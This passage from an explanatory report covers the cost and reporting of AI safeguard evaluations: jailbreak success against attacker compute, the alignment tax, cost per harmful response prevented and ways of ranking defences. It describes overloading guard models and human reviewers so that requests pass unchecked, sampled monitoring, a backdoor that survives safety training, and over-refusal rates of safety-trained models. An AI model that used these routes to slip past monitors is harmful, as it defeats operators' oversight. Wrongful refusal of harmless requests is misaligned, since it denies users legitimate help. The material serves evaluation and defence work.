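An attack success rate depends on how much effort the test allows the attacker. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) describes one model that complies with a harmful request immediately and another that refuses nine times and complies on the tenth attempt. A test that allows ten attempts gives both a success rate of 100%, although breaking the second model took ten times the effort.

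They propose measuring effort as the number of arithmetic operations the attack requires, and plotting the success rate against it. One summary of the curve is the compute at which attacks first succeed on a chosen share $\tau$ of requests, usually half:

$$C_{@\tau} = \min_{\lambda}\left\{\bar{C}(\lambda) : \hat{R}(\lambda) \ge \tau\right\}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the number of attempts allowed, $\hat{R}(\lambda)$ is the share of requests on which an attack has succeeded within that many attempts, and $\bar{C}(\lambda)$ is the average compute used per request. A higher value means a more robust model. Another summary, average efficiency, measures how much the risk rises per unit of compute the attacker uses, and is useful when attacks never succeed on half the requests.

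Ehghaghi and colleagues ran three kinds of attack on ten open models with up to 8 billion parameters, using 200 harmful requests and at most ten attempts on each. Their tenfold gap in compute is an illustration, and the gaps they measured between similar success rates were smaller. The least compute-intensive attack eventually succeeded on 99% of requests to the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 94% to the largest, but reaching 50% took 2.8 times as much compute on the largest model as on the smallest. On one model without safety training, all three attacks eventually reached 100%, but the most compute-intensive attack used 6.4 times as much compute as the least intensive to reach 50%.

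In other cases, the curves changed which model looked safer. Qwen3-4B has a version with additional safety training. Against one attack, the original was more robust at low compute and the safety-trained version at high compute, so the safer choice depends on the attacker's budget. Against the GCG attack, described in the first section, the extra training raised the success rate after ten steps from 36% to 67%. The compute needed to attack the safety-trained version successfully also varied about fivefold between categories of harm, with harassment among those that needed the most and cybercrime among those that needed the least.

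The multiples are only rough. A larger model uses more compute per attempt even if it resists attacks no better, and for a commercial model the provider does that computation while the attacker pays per token. Several of the reported totals for reaching the halfway mark are also hard to reconcile with the paper's formula. They are below 29 trillion operations, the minimum the formula gives for the judge model to check the response in a single attempt.

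Ten attempts is itself a small budget. Ehghaghi and colleagues list the compute needed to reach half the requests as infinite if an attack didn't get there within ten steps. For GCG, ten steps come to about 1,300 candidate evaluations, around 0.5% of the 256,000 queries that Robey and colleagues gave as its default. None of the attacks adapted to a particular defence, though doing so would probably have lowered the effort needed.

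Other researchers measure effort in units closer to what an attacker spends. *TRACE* (2026) divides the average budget per request by the attack success rate, which is the attacker's version of Irregular's cost per success, and compares the result with the same figure for the undefended model. If attacks on a defended model average 20 queries and succeed 10% of the time, each success takes 200 queries. If attacks on the undefended model average 2 queries and succeed 80% of the time, each success takes 2.5, so the defence has multiplied the queries needed by 80. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates the dollar cost of finding a reusable jailbreak. This estimate depends on how efficiently the attacker is assumed to spend, and the paper gives separate figures for an attacker who screens candidates cheaply first and one who tests every candidate in full.

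The number of conversational turns is also a budget. Cisco, which sells security products, tested 15 commercial models and found attack success rates of 2% to 65% when the attacker could send one message, and 8% to 88% over several turns. Conley and Chang (2026) note in the full report, *Proprietary Problems*, that the ranking of the models also changed, so a buyer who compared only the single-message scores could have picked the wrong model.

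### Which budget details a safety claim needs

Published results often omit the information a reader would need to judge any of this. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources that report results on their seven benchmarks, mostly announcements, system cards, papers and leaderboards:

| Detail | Sources that don't give it |
|---|---|
| Token budget | 69% |
| Limit on turns | 93% |
| Time limit | 77% |
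| Answers allowed per run | 46% |
| Runs per task | 56% |
| Limit on spending | 93% |

Some of the gaps may be harmless, since an evaluator who set no limit on turns might not think to say so, but a reader can't tell whether there was no limit or an unreported one. The problem also affects tests that bear directly on safety. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of their time, and found all three weak on listing test conditions.

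A good disclosure can be short. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), a paper on whether agents can build cheap software to replace themselves, gives each run 10 hours and 5 million tokens. It also states that an output token counts as two ordinary input tokens, and a cached input token as a tenth of one.

A claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability needs at least these details:

- **The cap**, and which tokens count toward it.
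- **Realized use**, including the share of runs that reached the cap.
- **Attempts**, meaning both the runs per task and the answers allowed in each run, with the rule for scoring them.
- **Feedback** the model received on its answers.
- **Time limits** on the whole run and on individual steps.
- **The stopping rule**, including any software that ends a run early.

Suppose a developer reports that a model solved 12% of a set of hacking tasks with a cap of 50 million tokens per run. If 3% of runs reached the cap and the success rate had stopped rising after 20 million tokens, 12% is probably close to the most the model can do with those tools. If 40% of runs reached the cap, the same score is weak evidence of whether the model is safe to release.

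## Whether added compute is a cost of safety

Suppose an operator lets a model reason for twice as long, and the model then resists more attacks and solves more mathematics problems. Evaluators who accept the same measurements might still count all, some or none of the extra tokens as a cost of safety, because they disagree about the baseline.

### Where the idea of an alignment tax comes from

Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry traces the term to a talk that the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave in August 2019. Christiano credited the idea to another researcher, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and described the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". He was talking about a possible tension between an AI robustly trying to do what he wants and being competent.

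According to LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, a reference page on an online forum, the tax can also consist of developers' time or extra compute. It ranges from no tax, where an aligned system performs as well as an unaligned one, to a tax so high that alignment destroys all performance. The page also gives Christiano's two responses to a tax between these extremes. Companies and governments can be willing to accept it, or researchers can reduce it, as Anthropic did with its classifiers.

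In 2017, Yudkowsky proposed on the Alignment Forum's *aligning adds time* page that a responsible project that hurries where it can would take longer than one that cuts every possible corner. The difference would be at least 50% or two years, whichever is less.

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, measured the tax as lost performance. They gave models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters a 4,600-word prompt containing 14 fictional conversations with a well-behaved assistant. Small models did worse on language and coding tests with the prompt. Large models did about as well with it as without it, and the 13-billion and 52-billion-parameter models trained on code did better. Askell and colleagues concluded that the prompt imposed little or no tax on large models.

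That is true of performance but not of compute. The prompt adds about 6,100 tokens to every request, assuming three quarters of a word per token. Askell and colleagues also trained models to behave as though the prompt were present, which removes those tokens but requires a round of training. The same alignment method can therefore use extra compute either when the model runs or during development, depending on how the developer applies it.

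### Lost capability, running cost and delay

Jan Leike, who was then at OpenAI, separated the costs that people had been calling by one name. Leike (2022), in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, lists:

- **Performance taxes**, when the aligned model does worse at something than the unaligned one.
- **Development taxes**, such as researchers' time, training compute and pay for people who rate responses. Leike's rough guess for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, was 5% to 20% of what GPT-3 had cost to develop.
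- **Time-to-deployment taxes**, meaning the delay between having a pretrained model and having a sufficiently aligned one. This took about nine months for GPT-3 and, by the time Leike wrote, about three months for a new model.

A guard model that runs on every request doesn't fit neatly into this list, so running cost needs its own entry. Leike does offer a way to put lost performance into the same unit. If an aligned model needs $T$% more compute per request to get back to the unaligned model's performance, the tax is $T$%. A model that always has to write two answers and keep the better one has a tax of 100%. If it needs four answers on 10% of tasks and one on the rest, the compute is

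$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 4 = 1.3$$

times the original, a tax of 30%. (Leike gave 40%, a slip that a commenter on the LessWrong copy of Leike's post pointed out.)

An evaluator can combine lost ability and added compute by expressing both as compute. Suppose safety training causes that 30% tax, and a guard model adds 20% to the compute of each answer it checks. If the guard checks every candidate answer, the total is 1.3 × 1.2 = 1.56 times the undefended model's compute. The conversion doesn't work if extra compute can't restore the lost ability, for instance because the model now refuses the task every time.

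Delay is harder to convert into a cost per request. It may cost a company a few months of revenue, but that loss doesn't make each request more expensive to run, so it doesn't appear in a comparison of running costs.

### Does safety training make models worse at reasoning?

The largest published performance tax comes from Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*. They took s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model, and trained it on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses. In one dataset, DirectRefusal, each response has a short, fixed piece of reasoning and then a refusal. In the other, SafeChain, the reasoning is long. They measured accuracy on three mathematics and science benchmarks, and the share of 1,000 harmful questions that received a harmful answer:

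| Model | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| With SafeChain added | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| With DirectRefusal added | 32.5% | 0.8% |

The safety training took 10 to 15 minutes on eight H200 cards, so it added negligible time and compute to development. But DirectRefusal left the model worse at reasoning than it had been before reasoning training. Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between safety and reasoning seems unavoidable when developers train for reasoning before safety.

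In their own results on another model, LIMO32B, however, SafeChain lowered accuracy on science questions from 49.5% to 41.4%, while harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. The model lost ability without becoming safer, so the loss looks more like damage from the training method than a consequence of making a model safe.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) includes a loss of general performance in its definition of a safety tax, stating that safety training "will inevitably sacrifice" this performance. Several groups have since made the loss much smaller by changing the training.

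Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, used the same DirectRefusal data but changed far less of the model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each weight matrix $W$ and trains a small addition to it:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} B A$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, then $B$ has 4,096 rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and 4,096 columns, and $\alpha$ is a scaling constant. With $r = 1$, training adjusts 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million. On models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, this produced about the same safety as training every weight, and reasoning accuracy stayed close to the original model's. Xue and Mirzasoleiman think refusing depends on only a few directions in the weights, so ordinary training disturbs many others unnecessarily. They didn't test jailbreaks, and the method stopped working when the goal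 was to preserve instruction following instead of reasoning.

*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the tax to training on fixed examples. In its method, the model writes its own responses during training, and a frozen copy of the model, with a safety instruction in its prompt, supplies a target for every token. The two copies differ most in the first ten tokens, where the model starts either to comply or to refuse, so training changes those tokens most. Fu and colleagues report a better trade-off between safety and reasoning than with *ThinkSafe* (2026), a method in which the model writes its safe examples once, before training. However, writing new responses throughout training takes compute, so developers may be using more compute during development to lose less performance.

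The strongest claim comes from Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, who say they effectively eliminate the tax. They define it as

$$\mathcal{T}_r = \max\bigl(\mathcal{J}_r(\theta_0) - \mathcal{J}_r(\theta),\ 0\bigr)$$

where $\mathcal{J}_r$ is reasoning performance, $\theta_0$ is the model before safety training and $\theta$ the model after it. At each training step, they calculate one update that would improve safety and one that would improve reasoning. If the two conflict, they remove the part of the safety update that works against reasoning. On a model with 7 billion parameters, average safety rose from 44.0 to 92.8 and general ability slipped from 65.5 to 64.8. On one with 14 billion, general ability rose from 73.4 to 73.8.

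These changes in ability are tiny. One of the five benchmarks has only 30 questions, so a single answer on it moves the overall average by 0.67 points, almost the whole drop for the 7-billion-parameter model. Within that average, however, the score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 39.8% to 33.7%. More seriously, the version with the headline safety score wrongly refused 47.7% of harmless prompts on three over-refusal tests, compared with 4.7% for the original model. Adding harmless examples to the training lowered this to 22.3% but slightly weakened safety. Sun and colleagues report all of this, but their definition of the tax covers only reasoning, so it excludes the refusals.

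The evidence therefore doesn't support a fixed trade-off between safety and ability. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that improving safety must reduce usefulness. That recommendation fits these results well, provided that usefulness includes answering harmless requests.

### Three ways to attribute the compute

Some people count all added compute as a cost because somebody has to pay for it, even if it brings other benefits. Leike argues that in a competitive market even a 10% tax might be prohibitive, since customers can easily switch to a provider that skips the safeguard. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) similarly argues that developers are more likely to adopt safety techniques that are simple to implement and do little harm to capabilities. There is little direct evidence. Leike cites OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which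 launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was less widely adopted, but he notes that the products also differed in other ways. On this view, evaluations should report the full difference in compute from the undefended system.

Others object that this overstates the cost when the same compute also improves the answers. Longer reasoning is an obvious example, and OpenAI's monitorability tax counts only part of the compute spent on it. More generally, an evaluator could count as a safety cost only the compute that the operator wouldn't have bought for quality alone. But outsiders can rarely check what an operator would have bought, so a company can attribute the compute to quality to make its safeguards look cheap, or to safety to get credit for the spending.

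A third view is that a product needs safeguards to be acceptable, so the unsafe system is the wrong baseline. A restaurant, for example, doesn't report refrigeration as overhead compared with serving spoiled food. Customers' choices give this view some support. According to Leike, most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to base models of similar size, and human raters on average preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 base model. But he adds that this comparison leaves out content restrictions and other safety measures. It shows that people want a model that follows instructions, but not whether they want one with a jailbreak filter.

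The reported overhead can depend heavily on the baseline. Suppose an undefended model costs $0.010 per request, and the operator adds $0.004 of reasoning and a $0.001 guard, for a total of $0.015. The overhead is $0.005 compared with the undefended model. If the operator would have bought $0.003 of the reasoning anyway for better answers, the overhead compared with that system is $0.002. If the cheapest system that meets the required safety standard costs $0.014, the overhead compared with that system is $0.001.

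| Baseline | Baseline cost | Added cost | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended model | $0.010 | $0.005 | 50% |
| Model with the reasoning the operator would buy anyway | $0.013 | $0.002 | 15% |
| Cheapest system that meets the standard | $0.014 | $0.001 | 7% |

The undefended baseline is the best one for a published figure because it requires the fewest assumptions. An evaluator can add the other two rows if the data allow. Someone who sees only the 7% can't work out how much overhead the standard itself adds, which a regulator or customer might want to know before agreeing to it.

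A high overhead also matters less in some uses than in others. Leike gives the example of using AI to do alignment research. If the research would cost 1% of a new model's development budget without any tax, a 1,000% tax would raise the cost to only 11%.

### Cost per harmful response prevented

An overhead of 50% or 7% is hard to judge without knowing what it buys. The incremental ratio divides the added cost by the harm prevented. For a safeguard that adds $c$ dollars to every request and lowers the attack success rate by a fraction $d$, when a fraction $a$ of requests are attacks, it is

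$$\frac{\Delta \text{cost}}{\Delta \text{harm}} = \frac{c}{a\,d}$$

Suppose a check costs $0.0005 per request and cuts the attack success rate by 20 percentage points, and one request in 20,000 is an attack. Over a million requests, the check costs $500 and prevents 10 of the 50 attacks from succeeding, or $50 per harmful response prevented.

Changing the attack rate or the severity changes the verdict, even though the benchmark result is the same 20 points throughout. The last two columns show the value of the harm prevented minus the cost of the check, per million requests:

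| Share of requests that are attacks | Cost per harmful response prevented | Net value if each does $10 of harm | Net value if each does $1,000 of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $2.50 | +$1,500 | +$199,500 |
| 1 in 20,000 | $50 | −$400 | +$9,500 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $2,500 | −$498 | −$300 |

An operator would need to know its own attack rate to find the right row, and it can't get that rate from a benchmark made up entirely of attacks. Severity is even harder to estimate because the average may depend on a very rare catastrophe. Some people will also refuse to put a dollar value on certain harms, but they can still use the cost per harmful response prevented, which doesn't require one.

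Who suffers the harm also matters. Suppose each harmful response does $1,000 of damage, but only $10 of it falls on the company. At one attack in 20,000, running the check leaves the company $400 worse off, although the check is worth $9,500 overall. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) describes a related "dangerous valley", in which a system is safe enough for its developer to want to deploy it but not safe enough for society to benefit.

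Several other things can make the simple ratio misleading:

- **Retries.** Suppose each attempt succeeds 40% of the time without the check and 20% with it. An attacker who makes up to ten independent attempts gets through 99.4% of the time without the check and 89.3% with it, a drop of 10 points instead of 20.
- **Wrongful refusals.** If the check blocks one harmless request in 1,000, it refuses about 1,000 harmless requests for the 10 harmful responses it prevents. Valuing each refusal at $1 triples the cost per harmful response prevented, from $50 to $150.
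- **Better alternatives.** Suppose a slower check costs $0.002 per request and cuts attack success by 25 points. Compared with no check, it costs $160 per harmful response prevented. Compared with the cheaper check, it adds $0.0015 for 5 more points, which comes to $600 for each additional one.

### Setting a risk limit first

Putting a price on each prevented harm may encourage companies to economize on safety. One response is to set a limit on risk first and then compare costs only among the systems that meet it, so that savings can't make up for exceeding the limit.

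A limit of 5% harmful answers would rule out SafeChain in the results from Huang and colleagues, however much more reasoning ability it preserved, while DirectRefusal would pass. An operator who finds DirectRefusal's 32.5% accuracy unacceptable would have to look for another training method, such as LoRA, rather than accept more harmful answers.

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, defines the burden of alignment in much the same way, as the amount of a resource that a given method needs to bring a model to a fixed safety target. Canale reanalysed public data on text classifiers of different sizes and found that the compute needed to bring attack success below 10% grows as

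$$B(N) \propto N^{0.60}$$

where $N$ is the model's size. A model ten times as large would need about four times as much compute for its defence (2.6 to 6 times, given the 95% interval). For this risk and method, the defence became relatively cheaper as models grew. Canale makes no claim that the same holds for today's leading models.

The reply fails when the limit applies to a poor measurement of risk. Canale uses a simple model to separate the alignment that an evaluation observes from the true level. Suppose developers have found and fixed $C$ failures, and $U$ others remain that the usual evaluation never detects. An extra audit finds each of those with probability $p$. Then

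$$A_{\text{observed}} = 1, \qquad A_{\text{audited}} = \frac{C}{C + pU}, \qquad A_{\text{true}} = \frac{C}{C + U}$$

Suppose a system has 90 fixed failures and 30 hidden ones, and an audit finds half of the hidden ones. The measured share of failures fixed is 100% before the audit and about 86% after it, but the true share is 75%. The system would therefore pass a required minimum of 80% even after the audit.

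Canale also tested a planted backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. Training removed it within 128 to 256 examples when the trainer knew the trigger. General safety training done without knowing the trigger left the backdoor in place at four of the five model sizes tested. If nobody knew to look for the trigger, a company following the rule could choose one of those four models because its safety training took little compute.

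Sampling error creates a similar problem. Suppose the limit is 5% attack success and the test has 100 attacks. A system with a true rate of 8% has an 18% chance of passing by luck. If a company tests ten cheap systems of this quality, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 86%. Choosing the cheapest system that passes therefore tends to select one that passed by luck, so the evaluator should test it again on new attacks.

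Even with perfect measurement, someone has to set the limit, and a company that sets its own can save money by relaxing it. The rule also gives no reason to prefer a system far below the limit to one just under it, even if the price difference is trivial. The incremental ratio can show whether going further below the limit is worth the extra money. If no system meets the limit, comparing costs can't help, and the operator has to decide whether to deploy anything at all.

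### When resource use becomes a safety risk

The compute and latency a safeguard adds can affect how much protection it gives, because operators may limit its use to reduce them. If a check makes a product noticeably slower, someone will suggest switching it off for paying customers, during busy hours or for requests that look routine. If the operator does so, the published attack success rate describes a configuration that many users never encounter.

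Checking only a sample of requests saves money in the same way, but less drastically. If the check in the earlier example runs on a random 10% of requests, it lowers the overall attack success rate by 2 percentage points instead of 20. The added cost also falls by 90%, so the cost per harmful response prevented is still $50. An evaluator who published only that ratio would leave out the 90% loss of protection.

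Sampling works better for finding attackers than for blocking individual attacks. If a monitor checks 10% of requests, someone who makes 30 attempts has a 96% chance of having at least one checked. Sampling might be a sensible way to use an expensive monitor if the operator reviews flagged accounts promptly, but only for harms that build up over many requests, because a single dangerous answer could get out before anyone looks.

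Expensive checks are also easier to overload. In the simplest queueing model, requests arrive at random at an average rate of $\lambda$ per second, the guard can handle $\mu$ per second on average, and the average time each request spends waiting and being checked is

$$W = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}$$

If a guard can handle 28 requests a second, about what GuardReasoner's timings implied for one card, its average response time is 0.125 seconds when 20 requests arrive each second. An attacker who sends another seven a second raises that average to one second, and if the total reaches 28 or more, the queue keeps growing. The attacker's requests needn't contain anything harmful. Long prompts, or prompts that make a reasoning guard write more, would overload it with fewer requests.

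An attacker can overload a cascade's second stage, and can overload human reviewers even more easily. If an operator sized the second stage for the 5.5% of exchanges that Anthropic's probe escalated, an attacker could double that stage's load by sending suspicious-looking requests equal to 5.5% of normal traffic.

When a check can't keep up with incoming requests, the operator can let them through unchecked, which attackers can exploit, or hold them back, which disrupts the service for everyone. Limiting how much each account can send makes an overload harder to cause. Falling back to a small, fast classifier preserves some protection while the main check recovers. An evaluator can test these measures by attacking the system under heavy load and recording both the attack success rate and the share of requests that received the full check.

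## Presenting safety and cost together

Once an evaluator has measured both protection and cost, the way they present the two can change which configuration looks best. Take four invented configurations:

| Configuration | Attack success | Added cost |
|---|---|---|
| A: no safeguard | 40% | 0% |
| B: a small classifier that checks the prompt | 22% | 2% |
| C: a self-check of the finished response | 12% | 57% |
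| D: five full responses and a rule that picks one | 15% | 400% |

C has roughly the overhead of the self-check priced in the section on tokens, and D has roughly that of the five samples priced there. C stops more attacks than D and costs less, so C dominates D. The choice between A, B and C depends on how much an operator would pay to stop an attack.

### Separate columns

A table like this one keeps the measurements separate, so readers can apply their own priorities. However, they have to find the dominated configurations themselves, which is easy with four rows and two columns but tedious with the eleven defences and half a dozen measures in the Mistral results earlier. Readers also may not notice that a measure is missing. For example, the table above wouldn't show it if C refused 30% of harmless requests.

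### Pareto plots

A Pareto plot puts cost on one axis and attack success on the other, with one point per configuration. A configuration is on the Pareto frontier if no other tested configuration matches or beats it on every measure and beats it on at least one. Here, A, B and C are on the frontier. The plot also shows how steep the trade-off is. Moving from A to B lowers attack success by 18 points for 2% more cost, and moving from B to C lowers it by another 10 points for a further 55% of the baseline's cost.

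A system can be on the frontier and still be a poor choice. For example, A is on the frontier despite an attack success rate of 40%, because nothing else costs as little. The frontier can also include systems that hardly anyone would deploy. If we plot the Mistral defences by latency and by unsafe prompts accepted, four of the eleven are on the frontier: ICD, Retokenization, PriorityGoal and Self-Defend. Neither axis measures how often a defence refuses ordinary requests, and Retokenization refused 29% of them and Self-Defend refused 68%.

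Adding over-refusal as a third measure would expose the problem, but it would also put more configurations on the frontier, because each would have another measure on which it could beat the others. In the invented set, D would return to the frontier if it refused fewer harmless requests than C.

Whether a paper measures money or time can also change which systems are on the frontier. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) draws a separate frontier for each. The research agents DR Tulu and o4-mini-deep-research are only on the money frontier, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 is only on the time frontier.

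Costs often vary so widely that a chart's cost axis needs a logarithmic scale. A logarithmic scale cannot show zero, which is the baseline's added cost, so the evaluator has to plot total cost (1.00, 1.02, 1.57 and 5.00 times the baseline) instead. Cutting off part of an axis makes small differences look large.

### Cost-controlled leaderboards

Researchers who test AI agents on ordinary tasks have used these plots for longer than researchers who test safeguards have. Kapoor and colleagues argued in *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) that agent evaluations must control for cost. They ran each agent five times on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and plotted average accuracy against average total cost, with error bars for both.

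They also drew straight lines between points on the frontier, because an operator can reach any point on a line by choosing at random between the two agents at its ends. Sending half the requests to B and half to C would give an average attack success rate of 17% at 29.5% added cost.

This works for accuracy but is risky for safety. An attacker whose prompt gets past B but not C can keep resending it until it reaches B. Against an attacker who does this, the mixture protects no better than B alone. The operator could assign each account permanently to one configuration, but the attacker could open more accounts.

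Kapoor and other researchers later built the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records accuracy and cost for every run. It started with nine models on nine benchmarks. According to *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), on average, less than a third of the models were on the cost-accuracy frontier for each benchmark. The most expensive run was on the frontier in only one of the nine benchmarks, so in the other eight, a cheaper run was at least as accurate.

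The leaderboard results also depend on whether cost is measured in tokens or dollars. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier of accuracy and tokens in three of eight benchmarks, but on the frontier of accuracy and dollars in only one. It used few tokens for its accuracy, but its price per token was high.

These results concern ability and come from models that are now a year or more old, but the practice of recording the cost of every run carries over to safeguards. That practice is still not universal. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) notes that the leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, doesn't provide the same detail on cost.

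### Curves over several budgets

Many safeguards have a setting that trades cost for protection, such as the number of responses to sample or the length of a checker's reasoning. A single data point doesn't show the effect of changing that setting. If D lowered attack success to 16% with two responses, at 100% added cost, the other three responses would lower it by only one more percentage point. Readers would then blame the method for waste caused by the evaluator's choice of setting.

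A curve with several settings per method shows this, as well as whether the ranking of two methods changes as the budget grows. It also provides the matched pairs needed for a compute-matched comparison. AISI used the same kind of curve to show capability rising with tokens.

The drawbacks of such curves are expense and clutter. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* puts the median cost of testing one agent on eight of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's benchmarks at roughly $800, so testing five settings would cost about $4,000 without repeats. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that the cost of a single benchmark run on that leaderboard varies by four orders of magnitude, so some curves cost far less than others. Each curve also relates only two measures, so over-refusal and delay need their own curves. A line drawn through three or four points makes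 the relationship look better established than it is.

### Why an average can reverse a ranking

A combined score turns everything into one number, so that anyone can sort the list. A common recipe, called min-max normalization, rescales each measure from 0 for the worst configuration in the set to 1 for the best:

$$z = \frac{x_{\text{worst}} - x}{x_{\text{worst}} - x_{\text{best}}}$$

The evaluator then averages the rescaled measures. For the invented set, with and without D:

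| Configuration | Safety | Cost | Average | Cost without D | Average without D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.96 | **0.80** |
| C | 1.00 | 0.86 | **0.93** | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| D | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.45 | – | – |

With D in the set, C scores 0.93 and B scores 0.82. Without D, B scores 0.80 and C scores 0.50, the same as using no safeguard. The ranking reverses even though B and C are unchanged and nobody comparing these two measures would choose D.

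The reversal happens because the cost scale depends on the most expensive configuration. Attack success spans 28 points in both versions (40% to 12%), but added cost spans 400 points with D and 57 without it. Equal weights therefore make one point of attack success worth 400/28 = 14.3 points of cost with D and 57/28 = 2.0 without it. C stops 10 more attacks in every 100 than B and costs 55 points more. Those 10 attacks are worth 143 points of cost when D is included, so C scores better than B. They are worth about 20 when D is excluded, so B scores better.

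Equal weights still imply a judgment about how much extra cost a gain in safety is worth, and here that amount depends on which other products are in the comparison. A company selling C would therefore have an incentive to include a product like D.

Fixing the ends of each scale before the test, for instance at 0% and 100%, prevents this kind of reversal. Someone still has to decide how much a point of attack success is worth, and it is clearer to state that value directly, for example as a cost per harmful response prevented.

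### A published combined score

Mia, Wu and colleagues published a score of this kind in *SoK: Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI* (September 2026). They built a simple agent with tools and memory and tested 16 defences and an undefended version, using Qwen3.5-4B and then Llama 3.1 8B to write the final response. The score uses results from XSTest's harmful and harmless prompts.

They rescale every measure from worst to best among the 17 configurations, then combine the results in three groups:

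- **Security** averages three rescaled measures: the share of harmful prompts handled safely, the share of all prompts handled correctly, and the share of harmless prompts answered in full.
- **Utility** is the average of three ratings that a judge model gives the responses, for relevance, quality and helpfulness.
- **Efficiency** for Qwen gives response time a weight of 40%, total tokens 30% and reasoning tokens 30%. For Llama, which has no reasoning-token counts, time gets 60% and total tokens 40%.

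The overall score is the plain average of the three groups. Mia and colleagues caution that scores can be compared only within one model, because the scaling differs between models.

Recalculating the Qwen scores from their published measurements reproduces their overall figures. It also allows a check on how much the ranking depends on SmoothLLM, which came 14th:

| Configuration | Security | Utility | Efficiency | Overall | Overall without SmoothLLM |
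|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Reminder | 98.2 | 100.0 | 62.4 | 86.8 | 84.5 |
| SafeProbing | 96.2 | 88.2 | 70.6 | 85.0 | 77.9 |
| No defence | 97.1 | 93.5 | 62.8 | 84.5 | 81.8 |
| SafeDecoding | 87.1 | 70.0 | 96.3 | 84.5 | 84.5 |
| SmoothLLM | 83.8 | 73.7 | 19.5 | 59.0 | – |
| Prompt Guard | 33.3 | 0.0 | 98.0 | 43.8 | 41.2 |

SmoothLLM took 825 seconds per request, and the next slowest defence took 194. When SmoothLLM sets the bottom of the scale, SafeProbing, at 141 seconds, scores 0.86 on the time measure, close to the 0.96 for Self-Reminder, at 67 seconds. Removing SmoothLLM lowers these scores to 0.33 and 0.78, and SafeProbing drops from second place to sixth. Self-Reminder stays first, but its lead over SafeDecoding shrinks from 2.4 points to less than 0.1. This is a milder version of the reversal in the invented example.

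How well first place survives other weights depends on which weight moves. Self-Reminder has the highest security and utility scores on Qwen, so giving either more weight only helps it. If the other two groups share the remainder equally, though, SafeDecoding overtakes it once efficiency counts for more than about 38%, which isn't far from the 33% that Mia and colleagues chose. On Llama, a defence called Self-Eval ranks first, and SafeProbing overtakes it once security counts for more than about 58%. An operator who cares mainly about security could easily use a weight that high. (One input also looks wrong. On Qwen, the table gives Self-Eval and Self-Reminder identical token counts, to two decimal places.)

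The contents of the security group are a bigger problem than the weights. Two of its three parts reward answering harmless prompts, which utility already rewards. On Llama, Self-Eval let through more harmful prompts than the undefended model (3.52% against 2.51%), but got a slightly higher security score because it refused fewer harmless ones. A difference of about two harmful responses in 200 prompts doesn't prove that Self-Eval makes the model less safe, but readers would reasonably expect a security score to measure resistance to attack.

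The score also leaves out jailbreaks. Mia and colleagues ran nine kinds on Llama and reported the results separately. On average, 34.0% succeeded against the undefended model, 17.8% against Self-Eval and 5.1% against SafeProbing. If these averages replace the results for plain harmful questions in the security group, SafeProbing moves to first place and the undefended model drops from second to seventh. The conclusion that having no defence is among the best options for Llama therefore depends on testing with openly harmful requests.

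Prompt Guard has the highest efficiency score on Qwen because it rejected every harmless prompt in the test, and rejections use few tokens. Mia and colleagues point out this effect and advise against interpreting efficiency separately from utility. Their separate tables are useful because readers can see the refusals there, and an operator can reweight the measurements or exclude a defence it would never consider.

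### What official guidance asks for

In January 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, released a draft called *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, written by its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary.

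In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, made up of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, published guidance that builds on NIST's draft. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is for outside evaluators who run existing tests. One of its three design principles is "cost control", but this refers to the evaluator's own spending, such as how many test items and repeats the budget allows. The guidance does not cover tests of safeguards or agents.

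The same document notes that the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity (results obtained under test conditions hold in the real world) and reproducibility. The Code binds only the companies that sign it. Cost reporting is not one of these three requirements, but reproducing a result requires knowing the token budget and the reasoning setting.

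For someone comparing safeguards, the items sort as follows:

| Item | Status |
|---|---|
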